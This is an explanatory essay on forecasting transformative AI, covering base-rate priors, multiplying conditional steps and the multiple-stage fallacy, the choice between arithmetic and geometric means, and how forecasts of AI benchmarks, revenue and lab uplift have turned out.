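Davidson counts two cases in the past 10,000 years of technology transforming society, the Neolithic and industrial revolutions. Simple division gives a rate of 1 in 5,000 per year. He assumes instead that a transformation is more likely in years with faster technological progress, which raises the estimate for 1957 to between 1 in 130 and 1 in 40. AGI is only one of the technologies that could transform society, so its probability should be lower. With only two cases, the assumption about progress affects the estimate far more than the data do.

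The third class guards against assigning too high a probability to every exciting project. Davidson supposes that researchers are pursuing about ten transformative technologies, and he expects fewer than 0.5 of them, on average, to arrive in a decade. The mathematical conjectures have the best data of the four classes, but he considers them the least relevant because solving a conjecture may have little in common with building AGI.

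Other reference classes give different base rates. Davidson's reviewers suggested age-old ambitions such as immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the Moon. People have flown to the Moon, but most of the others remain out of reach. The view that "the world doesn't change that fast" also depends on the reference class, in this case on how much history it covers. Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, points out in *Forecasting transformative AI* that the world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, which makes an AI-driven boom look very unlikely. Over all of economic history, however, growth has mostly accelerated, and one model that extends this trend predicts explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Karnofsky doesn't treat that as his main forecast.

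### Davidson's results, and the years since

Davidson's central probability of AGI by the end of 2036 is 4% if each calendar year counts as one trial. Because AI research was growing at about 11% a year, compared with roughly 4% for a typical research field, he also counts each year of AI research as between two and three ordinary years, which raises the probability to 8%. Defining trials instead by growth in the computing power used to train the largest AI systems raises it to 15%, partly because he expected computing to become cheaper and developers to spend more on it.

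He combines these versions, giving each an initial weight of 30% and the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI can never be built. He then reduces the weight of any version that made AGI likely by 2020. For example, suppose the starting weights are equal for first-trial probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. By 2020, the weights would be about 7%, 36% and 56%, because 64 years of failure would be unlikely if the first figure were right. This would lower the probability of AGI by 2036 from 9.5% to 5.4%.

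| AGI by the end of | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | 1% to 18% |
| 2060 | 13% | 3% to 25% |
| 2100 | 20% | 5% to 35% |

The figures for 2060 come from Karnofsky's account of the report. They all refer to computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Karnofsky's own forecasts were higher. He gave AI that can automate the work behind scientific and technological progress a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He argued that ordinary evidence could close the gap. Moving from 13% to 50% takes evidence that is about seven times as likely if AGI arrives by 2060 as if it doesn't.

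The estimates in the table assume only that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020. Davidson calculated that the 8% for 2036 would fall to 4.6% if nobody had built it by 2025 either. Much of that drop reflects the shorter time left. In the calendar-year version, the probability for a fixed deadline falls in proportion to the years remaining, from 4.2% with 16 years left to 2.9% with 11. The probability of AGI within the next ten years hardly changes, from 2.7% at the end of 2020 to 2.6% in 2026.

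The larger problem is that the method ignores evidence of AI progress. It counts each year since 2020 as a failure, just as it would if AI had made no progress, although AI systems have often passed benchmarks sooner than forecasters expected. Davidson left this evidence out to give people a starting point they could adjust. He also warned that such a starting point is of little use when much better evidence is available, such as a company's announced release date for its next phone. The evidence about AGI is weaker than that, but there is more direct evidence about AI now than there was in 2021. His estimates are therefore less suitable as forecasts than they were, and more useful as fallback probabilities for someone whose argument about AI progress may be wrong.

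Counting failures by year also requires a clear yes or no for each year. As AI systems take over more kinds of work, people may disagree about whether a particular year was a failure, and the formula cannot count partial success.

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains that the framework models AI development as a sequence of Bernoulli trials, which are repeated attempts with the same chance of success. Real research doesn't fit this model because later work builds on earlier work, and it is hard to say what the "first trial" was. Davidson agrees that the assumption is false but argues that it matters little, because the formula is one reasonable way of spreading probability over the total effort that AGI might need. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several independent parts. With the chance of success in the first century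 held fixed, these raised the calendar-year forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to between 5.4% and 6.9%. Moving N from 300 to 100 changes the forecast more, so disagreement about the reference classes matters more than disagreement about the trials.

### The record of technology forecasts

Predicted breakthroughs would make a useful reference class because they include the ones that never came, which a list of successes leaves out. Davidson proposed collecting ambitious technological predictions from about 1850 to 1920 and counting how many came true, but left this for future research. Without such a count, people tend to argue from famous mistaken predictions.

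In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine", and nine years later physicists had a working nuclear reactor. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon made the opposite mistake in 1965, when he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. People remember both forecasts because they were wrong, so they are a selected sample, like Alexander's list of dismissed inventions. Suppose experts had dismissed 200 technologies in 1933 and ten of them existed twenty years later. An expert who gave each technology a 0.1% chance would have been badly overconfident, even though 95% of the dismissals were right. Calculating the 5% error rate requires all 200 forecasts.

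For AI, Karnofsky summarises a review also published by Open Philanthropy. *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* used histories of the field to check the common belief that AGI has always been "just around the corner". It found that excitement seems to have peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people often exaggerate how optimistic even the best-known predictions of that period were. After about 1973, few experts seem to have discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the earlier disappointment. A second wave of excitement in the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", commercial programs for narrow tasks.

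On this account, researchers were too optimistic about human-level AI during one period, when they knew and influenced one another. That is a reason to distrust a 99.9% forecast based on enthusiasm in the field. It gives little support to a 0.1% forecast based on "they always say that", which counts one shared mistake as many separate ones. The review also doesn't provide an error rate, so nobody can use it to calculate how far to adjust a forecast.

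### When no reference class seems to fit

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no reference class is close enough to human extinction caused by AI to justify a number. They accept that closeness is a matter of degree. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one, and an insurer's estimates of accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it uses for comparison. Political events are harder to classify. Greece leaving the euro could have counted as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. Extinction caused by AI is further from past experience than any of these. People have compared it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none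 of these cases helps to estimate whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

They don't think a forecaster's track record can substitute for a base rate. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it, because skill at one kind of question may not carry over to the other. They see a similar problem with correcting a forecast for the chance that its model is wrong, because the model can't be used to estimate that chance, or the risk if it is wrong.

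Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes them a justification they could reasonably be expected to accept, and that a guess in the form of a percentage is not enough. They do not object to such forecasts as academic work. They also think forecasts of AI's capabilities and economic effects can be useful if the questions are clear, because forecasters can build a relevant track record on such questions. Their objection therefore applies more strongly to a probability of extinction than to a probability that AI will reach a defined level of ability by a certain date.

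The usual reply, much like Tetlock's to Taleb, is that refusing to give a number still leaves a decision to make. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would prevent a disaster costing $10 trillion. Based on average costs alone, the measure is worthwhile if the chance of the disaster is above 1 in 10,000. A government that rejects it because nobody can justify a probability acts the same as one that believes the chance is below 1 in 10,000. The government needs some view on whether the chance is above that threshold, though it may not need an exact forecast.

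Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of calculation because a large enough imagined loss can justify almost any policy, however small its probability. They want governments to choose policies that work across a range of possible risks and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They also say governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase the risk. A reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader added that policies should also do more good than harm if the risk turns out to be high.

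Policies that pass both tests can be justified without a risk estimate, but some decisions have no such option, because a restriction that would be wasteful at a risk of 1 in a million could be well justified at 10%. In those cases, the lack of a reference class is a reason to distrust both figures. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. This is a view about how governments should treat their citizens, and it can be right even if the risk is high.

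## Small probabilities that come from multiplying many steps

A forecaster who finds no reference class for transformative AI can divide its arrival into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply the results. Ten steps with a 50% chance each give about 0.1%, although none of the individual estimates seems overconfident. If the forecaster arrived at 0.1% this way, correcting each estimate for overconfidence may barely change the result, or may lower it.

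### Ten steps to transformative AGI by 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, uses this method. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They used the contest's definition of AGI, which is roughly AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They took "human cost" to mean $25 an hour, including a share of the training cost and a robot body where the job needs one. An AI as intelligent as a person would not count if it cost far more to run than a person's wages. The systems must also be in use on a large scale by 2043.

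Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Developers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | Progress is fast, but driving and radiology proved harder to automate than experts expected |
| AGI learns faster than people do | 40% | Skilled work takes people 20 to 30 years of practice |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | This needs roughly a hundred-thousandfold improvement |
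| Manufacturers build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | The world might need 40 million new robots a year |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | AGI could need anything from 300,000 to a billion silicon wafers |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | Governments will probably react to threats to jobs and security |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | An expensive superintelligence might advise people to slow down |
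| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | An invasion of Taiwan could stop most production of AI chips |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | Engineered pandemics become more likely |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% | A depression has about a 10% chance, and half of them would cause too long a delay |
| **All ten steps** | **0.4%** | |

The 16% probability for running costs lowers the product most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ arithmetic operations per second. An AGI that needed as many would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour on the best chips of 2023. They give a 98% chance that computing becomes at least about ten times cheaper and a 48% chance that it becomes at least about a hundred times cheaper. The rest of the saving has to come from the AGI needing far less computation than a brain. They divide the amount it might need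 into ten bands, from a hundred-thousandth of the brain's computation or less to a hundred thousand times as much or more, and give each band a 10% chance. About 10 of the 16 percentage points come from the lowest band.

Sanders said in an online discussion of the paper that he could easily be persuaded to lower the brain estimate somewhat, and that lowering it by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%. The product would then be between 0.6% and 0.9%.

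Since these estimates were made in 2023, AI systems have often passed benchmarks sooner than forecasters expected, which weakens the case for giving algorithms only 60%. This progress has less bearing on the 40% for fast learning, because that estimate concerns skills that people learn by acting in the world and waiting for the result. In the paper's example, an AI chef that refines its technique after each of a hundred soufflés still has to wait for each one to bake. Rapid progress in software is also consistent with the paper's prediction of "stunning" advances that fall short of its definition of transformative AI.

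Even if the first two steps were now certain, the product would rise only to 1.7%. If the third were certain too, it would be about 10%. The progress of 2025 and 2026 therefore changes the total greatly only if it also changes the outlook for running costs, robots and chip factories. Sanders said that self-driving taxis that are common across the United States by 2030 but rare elsewhere would match his view, and that taxis that quickly learn to drive in new countries would be strong evidence that he was too pessimistic.

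### The multiple-stage fallacy

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of estimate the "multiple-stage fallacy". The multiplication itself is sound. For three steps A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

He objects that people put the wrong numbers into it. The wiki article *multiple stage fallacy* gives an example. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each stage, and so at most about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

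The low total may have been reasonable, but Silver's probabilities for the last two stages were probably too low. If Trump got through the first four, he would be a much stronger candidate than Silver had thought, and so more likely to get through the rest.

The first problem on Yudkowsky's list, which *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes in full, is this failure to condition on earlier success. For example, suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and two steps each have a 90% chance of success if it is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. Each step has a 50% chance on its own, so multiplying gives 25%. But the chance that both succeed is the average of 81% and 1%, or 41%. Once the first step has succeeded, progress is probably fast, and the second step has an 82% chance. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know this rule rarely move their estimates far enough,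 because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one.

The next problem on his list is that people overlook other ways of reaching the goal, and so treat optional steps as necessary. Another is that they prefer moderate probabilities. If ten steps each have a 95% chance, multiplying them gives about 60%. Someone who finds 95% too bold and uses 85% instead gets about 20%. A sceptic can also keep adding steps until the product is as small as they like.

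According to the wiki article, people who have read about overconfidence are especially at risk of this error. In the Trump case, the market's 75% meant something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then surviving the convention. A reader who knows that people are often wrong when they claim 90% confidence might have objected that both figures were too high. They might also lower each of ten steps from 95% to 90%, in line with the Good Judgment Project's record. That alone would reduce the product from about 60% to about 35%.

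*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that multiplying conditional probabilities gives answers that are systematically too low, though its author is 75% confident of being largely right. Yudkowsky goes further and recommends never using the method.

The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that forecasts near 100% can go wrong in the opposite way. Suppose someone lists ten routes to transformative AI and gives each a 30% chance. If the routes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. But a chip shortage or a strict law could block several routes at once, which makes the true figure lower. The 0.4% forecast has the same form, since it is equivalent to a 99.6% chance that at least one of ten steps fails.

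### The case for splitting a forecast into steps

Yudkowsky called one of the blogger jefftk's estimates an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. The estimate concerned cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. jefftk answered that he had made each step's probability conditional on the earlier steps. For example, he thought it unlikely that simulating a frozen person's brain would prove too expensive, since a civilisation that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He also considered other routes, such as physically reviving the body, which he gave a probability of less than 0.1%. He says he wasn't looking for a low answer, because he had chosen in advance the probability at which he would sign up.

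He concedes that it is hard to fully absorb what it would mean for the earlier steps to succeed, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. The first version of his estimate was also flawed because it included so many categories of "other" failure that together they gave a 75% chance of failing for unlisted reasons.

His best positive evidence comes from business. Companies often estimate how many people will complete a process, such as a purchase, by multiplying the shares who get through each stage, which they can measure. He reports these estimates do much better than guessing the total. But nobody can measure how often the invention of AGI algorithms leads to cheap robots. jefftk himself asked for more examples, because two alleged failures can't show whether the method usually helps or hurts.

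Splitting a forecast into steps also makes it easier to debate. In the debate over the 2043 paper, critics could attack particular numbers, and Sanders could say which ones he would change. If the paper had given only its final forecast of 0.4%, they would have had much less to discuss.

### Are the ten steps conditional, and are they necessary?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection. They write that any product of ten probabilities is almost certain to be low, and that theirs would be unfair if it left out parallel routes or failed to condition each step on the earlier ones. They say their 46% for chip and electricity production already assumes progress toward AGI, and that their unconditional figure would be much lower. They also put the risk of regulation and war higher in a world on the way to AGI.

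The conditioning is still incomplete in places. One critic noted that if chip production had grown massively, as the fifth step requires, much less of it would probably depend on Taiwan, so a war there would do less damage. Sanders called this a great criticism and accepted that the estimated risk of derailment might therefore be too high.

The paper responds to the objection about parallel routes by arguing that its steps are general enough to cover almost any design. It assumes, however, that AGI will run on ordinary semiconductor chips, and spends many pages arguing that nothing will replace them in time. Critics were more concerned about whether the steps are necessary. A good enough algorithm needs fewer chips, and a clever enough AI can work with clumsier robots, so strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. One critic compared the method to estimating the chance that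 the sum of five random quantities will be above average by requiring each quantity to be above average. The correct answer is 50%, but this method gives 1 in 32, or about 3%.

Sanders replied that the estimates are conditional and that the cost and production steps average over many possible computing needs. That deals with some of the trade-offs, but conditioning can't make an optional step necessary. Multiplying the ten numbers estimates only the chance that all ten steps succeed. The probability of the event also includes the chance that it happens even though at least one step fails.

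The paper includes five ways for progress to go off track but gives no separate probability to events that could put it back on. Another critic tried to estimate the effect of adding three such events: an international race to build AGI, scientific breakthroughs by an AGI that is still too expensive to count, and an economic boom that increases investment in AI. If each had a 5% chance of making the deadline achievable after all, the total probability would rise from 0.4% to about 14%. With a 1% chance each, it would rise to about 3%.

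Sanders agreed that including such events was very reasonable and would give much higher numbers. But the 14% is generous. As the critic acknowledged, a world that would otherwise miss the deadline might miss it by decades. A boom might not make up that much time. A 1% chance for each rescue is easier to believe and is still enough to contradict the paper's title.

The estimate also depends heavily on the definition of transformative AGI. Sanders said he would have given a higher probability to AGI that is merely as smart as people, or to AI that more than doubles world output. His rough guess for transformative AGI by 2053 was 3%, and the paper's estimate for 2100 is 41%.

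### Shrinking each step or shrinking the product

Suppose a reader accepts the ten steps but thinks Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are overconfident. The reader could shrink each step's probability towards 50% in log-odds and then multiply, or multiply first and then shrink the product. The two orders give very different answers.

| Correction | Each step shrunk, then multiplied | Multiplied, then shrunk |
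|---|---|---|
| None (g = 1) | 0.40% | 0.40% |
| Moderate (g = 0.8) | 0.41% | 1.2% |
| Strong (g = 0.5) | 0.33% | 6.0% |
| Complete (g = 0) | 0.10% | 50% |

With a g of 0.8, the 16% for running costs rises to 21%, the 40% to 42% and the 46% to 47%. Together these increases raise the product by about 40%. The other seven estimates are above 50%, so they fall. For example, each 90% becomes 85%, and the 95% becomes 91%. The seven decreases together lower the product by about 27%, which almost cancels the rise.

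The last row of the table explains the difference. Shrinking each of ten steps towards 50% amounts to shrinking the whole towards 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The original 0.4% is above that, so a strong correction lowers it. Shrinking the product instead moves it towards 50%. There is little reason to choose either target. For the whole to have a target of 50%, each step would need a target of about 93%, and a g of 0.8 would then give 2.3%.

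Whether to correct the probabilities before or after multiplying them depends on what the reader thinks is wrong. Sanders attributes the small product to his uncertainty about the future, since the individual estimates run from 16% to 95%. If the only problem is ordinary overconfidence in each judgment, the reader should correct each step, and the answer stays near 0.4%. But if the list of steps is wrong, correcting their probabilities can't fix it, and the reader has to adjust the product, ideally by estimating the missing routes or by allowing for the chance that the whole argument fails. A record of how often events happened after people had calculated a 0.4% chance by multiplying steps would also justify correcting the product, but nobody seems to have collected one.

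A small change in the typical step's probability has a large effect on the product. The ten estimates have a geometric mean of about 58%. Raising that to 70% would give a product of 3%, and raising it to 79% would give 10%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think a product above 10% would require unreasonably high probabilities, and that even 3% is unlikely.

### When all the steps share an error

Errors in different steps cancel only if they are independent. Suppose a reader thinks each of the ten estimates is equally likely to be one unit too low or one unit too high in log-odds. The 60% for algorithms should then be either 80% or 36%, and the 16% for running costs either 34% or 7%. If the errors are independent, the overall probability is the product of the ten steps' average probabilities, which is 0.41%.

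Suppose one mistaken belief about the speed of AI progress makes all ten estimates too low or all ten too high. The true product is 6.7% if they are all too low and about 0.004% if they are all too high. The average of the two is 3.3%, eight times the original forecast, even though no step is more uncertain than before. The first case raises the average far more than the second lowers it, because the product can't fall below zero.

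A shared error is plausible for the first five steps, since better AI would help to design chips, train robots and find more efficient algorithms, but it is less plausible for pandemics. Perfect conditioning would remove the problem, because anyone who had seen five steps succeed would conclude that the estimates had been too pessimistic and raise the rest. The reader's adjustment therefore only needs to cover the part of this increase that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders failed to anticipate. Adding the full increase to estimates that are already conditional would count some of it twice.

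### "Dissolving AI Risk" and the mean over possible worlds

A forecaster can give each step a range of probabilities instead of a single number and let a computer combine the ranges. The essay "Dissolving AI Risk" did this for a catastrophe caused by an AGI that escapes human control. It drew a probability for each step from survey answers, multiplied the draws to get the risk in one simulated world, and repeated this many times. About 33% of the worlds had a risk below 1%, while about 8% had a risk above 35%. The essay's headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds across these worlds. The arithmetic mean was 9.65%.

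A critic objected that only the arithmetic mean can serve as a degree of belief. If W stands for a possible world, the rules of probability give

P(catastrophe) = sum over all W of P(W) × P(catastrophe|W)

which is the arithmetic mean, weighted by how likely each world is. The critic's example was a bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose. You don't know whether your chance of winning is 1% or 49%, and think both equally likely. Your overall chance is 25%, so the bet gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, at which the bet would seem to lose $11. Someone who relied on it would turn down a good bet.

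The gap between the arithmetic and geometric means grows as a forecaster multiplies more uncertain steps. Suppose each of ten independent steps is equally likely to have a 20% or an 80% chance. The arithmetic mean of the product is about 0.1%, the same as if every step had a chance of exactly 50%. The geometric mean is about 0.01%. Uncertainty about the steps therefore makes the geometric mean roughly a tenth of what it would be if every step were exactly 50%, even though the event is no less likely.

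The essay's author replied that the geometric mean of odds is a common way to pool forecasts from different people. The critic agreed that it could be suitable for pooling the survey respondents' estimates of each step. But once the simulation treats the results as possible versions of the real world, only the arithmetic mean gives the overall chance of catastrophe. The prize the author had entered also described probabilities as fair betting odds, though it allowed entrants to use other interpretations.

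The author cared more about the spread than about either mean, and said that no single number should replace the full distribution. The critic replied that the spread depends on how one describes the uncertainty. A 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball can be an even chance of a 9.9% or a 10.1% risk, or a 10% chance of a 99.1% risk and a 90% chance of a 0.1% risk. A person who must bet before learning anything more should accept the same odds in both cases. The spread matters to someone who can find out which world they are in before acting, or who has a safety measure that works in only some worlds.

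## How forecasts of AI progress near the extremes have turned out

Nobody can score a forecast of transformative AI until its deadline passes, but many shorter-range forecasts about AI have already come due. Some come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared them with participants' 2022 forecasts.

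### AI tests and green technology in the XPT

Four of the questions concerned the performance of AI systems. Three were about scores on standard tests, known as benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome, before and after shrinking it towards 50% in log-odds with a g of 0.7.

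| Outcome | Superforecasters | After shrinking | Domain experts | After shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 16.9% | 21.4% | 28.7% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 14.3% | 25.0% | 31.7% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 27.6% | 43.5% | 45.4% |
| Olympiad gold level by 2025 | 2.3% | 6.8% | 8.6% | 16.1% |
| **Average** | 9.7% | 16.4% | 24.6% | 30.5% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. An earlier contest had already shown that forecasters could make this mistake. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked professional forecasters to predict the best MATH score for June 2022. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they predicted 12.7%, many of them considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely, and progress was much faster than that. The XPT began that same June, yet its participants also underestimated progress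 on MATH. In Steinhardt's follow-up contest for 2023, AI experts underestimated progress by more than the forecasters did, so the experts' greater accuracy in the XPT may not generalize.

Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both AI and green technology, so they were less accurate on AI but more accurate on green technology. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

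Individual participants did much better than a sample of the educated public, but they failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The participants' median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but not the trend rule. So the Olympiad result doesn't show that the tournament's small probabilities were generally too small.

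### How much shrinking the misses justify

The standard correction raises the superforecasters' 2.3% only to 6.8%, so the outcome would still have been a surprise. Raising 2.3% to 25% would take a g of about 0.29, which would also turn a 1% forecast of an unrelated disaster into 21%. To reach 25% by linear mixing with a target of 50%, the target would need a weight of 48%, which amounts to treating the forecast as uninformative almost half the time.

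A g of 0.7 might still have improved the superforecasters' scores. Under the logarithmic score, raising the 2.3% forecast on the Olympiad question to 6.8% reduces the loss by 1.08 nats. The same correction raises a 1% forecast to 3.9%, which adds 0.029 nats to the loss if the event doesn't happen. The gain on the Olympiad question would offset the added loss on about 37 such forecasts, or about 61 under the Brier score. But all of that gain comes from one event. If an AI system had first reached gold level in 2026 instead, the correction would have made the score on this question slightly worse.

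### Whether four benchmarks are four observations

If each probability in the table is the chance a group gave to a result at least as good as the actual one, a well-calibrated group's probabilities should average about 50% over many questions, because a tenth of results should fall in each tenth of its forecasts. With four independent questions, such a group would average 9.7% or less about 0.1% of the time, and 24.6% or less about 4% of the time. If the four results always rose and fell together, they would amount to a single question, and the chances would be about 10% and 25%.

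The four XPT questions are probably closer to one independent question than to four, because better language models would have raised the scores on all four tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* similarly notes that models' scores on several newer benchmarks are correlated, perhaps because the benchmarks measure the same underlying ability. If the forecast errors on any two of the XPT questions had a correlation of 0.7, the four together would carry about as much information as 1.3 independent questions. The experts' misses could then easily be bad luck. The superforecasters' misses are harder to attribute to luck, but they are weak grounds for estimating a correction.

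### Overconfidence or a wrong view of AI progress

All four results were better than expected, including the QuALITY score, which the experts had given a 43.5% chance. If the forecasters had only been overconfident, some results should also have been worse than they expected. The pattern suggests they underrated AI progress in particular, which calls for raising the odds in all their AI forecasts. On the Olympiad question, for example, the experts' odds were four times the superforecasters'. Raising the odds of fast progress in every technology would have made the forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture worse.

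The superforecasters also had to predict three years of research rather than judge a system they could try out. By 2025 the medal was much less surprising. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that two months before the medal, Google had announced that one of its models had solved a medium-hard problem from that year's US olympiad. Giving the medal a 2.3% chance would have been less excusable in June 2025 than in 2022.

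Even a careful model can fail because of one input. Bio Anchors, by the AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra, estimated when developers would have enough computing power for transformative AI. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, as quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, finds that this model and a later version by Tom Davidson were roughly right about spending and the price of computing, but badly wrong about algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year. A wider range for that input could have covered the true rate, so the error was partly overconfidence. But shrinking the final probability towards 50% would not have shown which input to reconsider.

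### Forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest began a survey asking people to forecast what would happen in AI during 2025. Most of the 421 respondents had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts with the results.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
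|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
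| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Where two scores appear for the time of the survey, the second includes o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open. The forecasts were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI later found that many of that benchmark's tests reject correct solutions, which may have held scores down. The largest miss was on revenue. The $4.7 billion starting figure was out of date, but Epoch AI thinks most people would have forecast less than $20 billion even with a current one. Cotra, who came third in the survey, writes in Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were also somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

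By contrast, *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes rapid AI progress up to 2027, mostly overestimated the speed of progress. AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, estimates in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, a change that the scenario puts one year away would take about a year and a half. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

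The 65% depends on how the group weights its predictions. Seven of the 15 are about computing power, so the group averages within categories first. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. All three figures count against a near-certain forecast that events will keep to the scenario's dates, but they don't support a near-zero forecast for the following decade, because two thirds of the scenario's very fast pace is still fast.

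### Two forecasting panels and a laboratory trial

The Forecasting Research Institute has continued to find experts underestimating benchmark scores. In late 2025, the median expert on its panel expected the best score on the hardest problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A quarter of the superforecasters, however, had predicted at least 60% by 2030.

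A reader pointed out that this set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. When the panel made its forecasts, each of the four best models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. A model with a 20% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about 16% of the time, so some of the jump could be luck. A result that arrives five years before the median forecast is a large miss, but without each expert's range, we can't tell how likely the experts thought it was.

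The same Institute found the opposite error in biology. In a randomised trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use the language models available in summer 2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports what 77 forecasters had expected.

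| Group | Success with the internet only | Success with language models too |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| **Actual result** | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual rates amount to about five and four successes. With so few, the true success rate with language models could be from about 1% to 13%. The overall forecast of 27% was therefore clearly too high, while the 12% forecast for the internet alone may have been about right. The superforecasters were more accurate this time because they forecast lower rates, though the differences between the groups are uncertain.

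Respondents to the AI Digest survey had underestimated the probability on a related question. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and it did. Both results can be right, because a company's safety rating does not measure a novice's success in the lab. A forecaster who expects models to do well on tests may still be wrong about how much they help an untrained person handle cells.

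The trial also changed some much smaller probabilities. The forecasters had estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The trial's results concerned one route to such an outbreak. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing them, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%, a change far smaller than the spread of the original answers.

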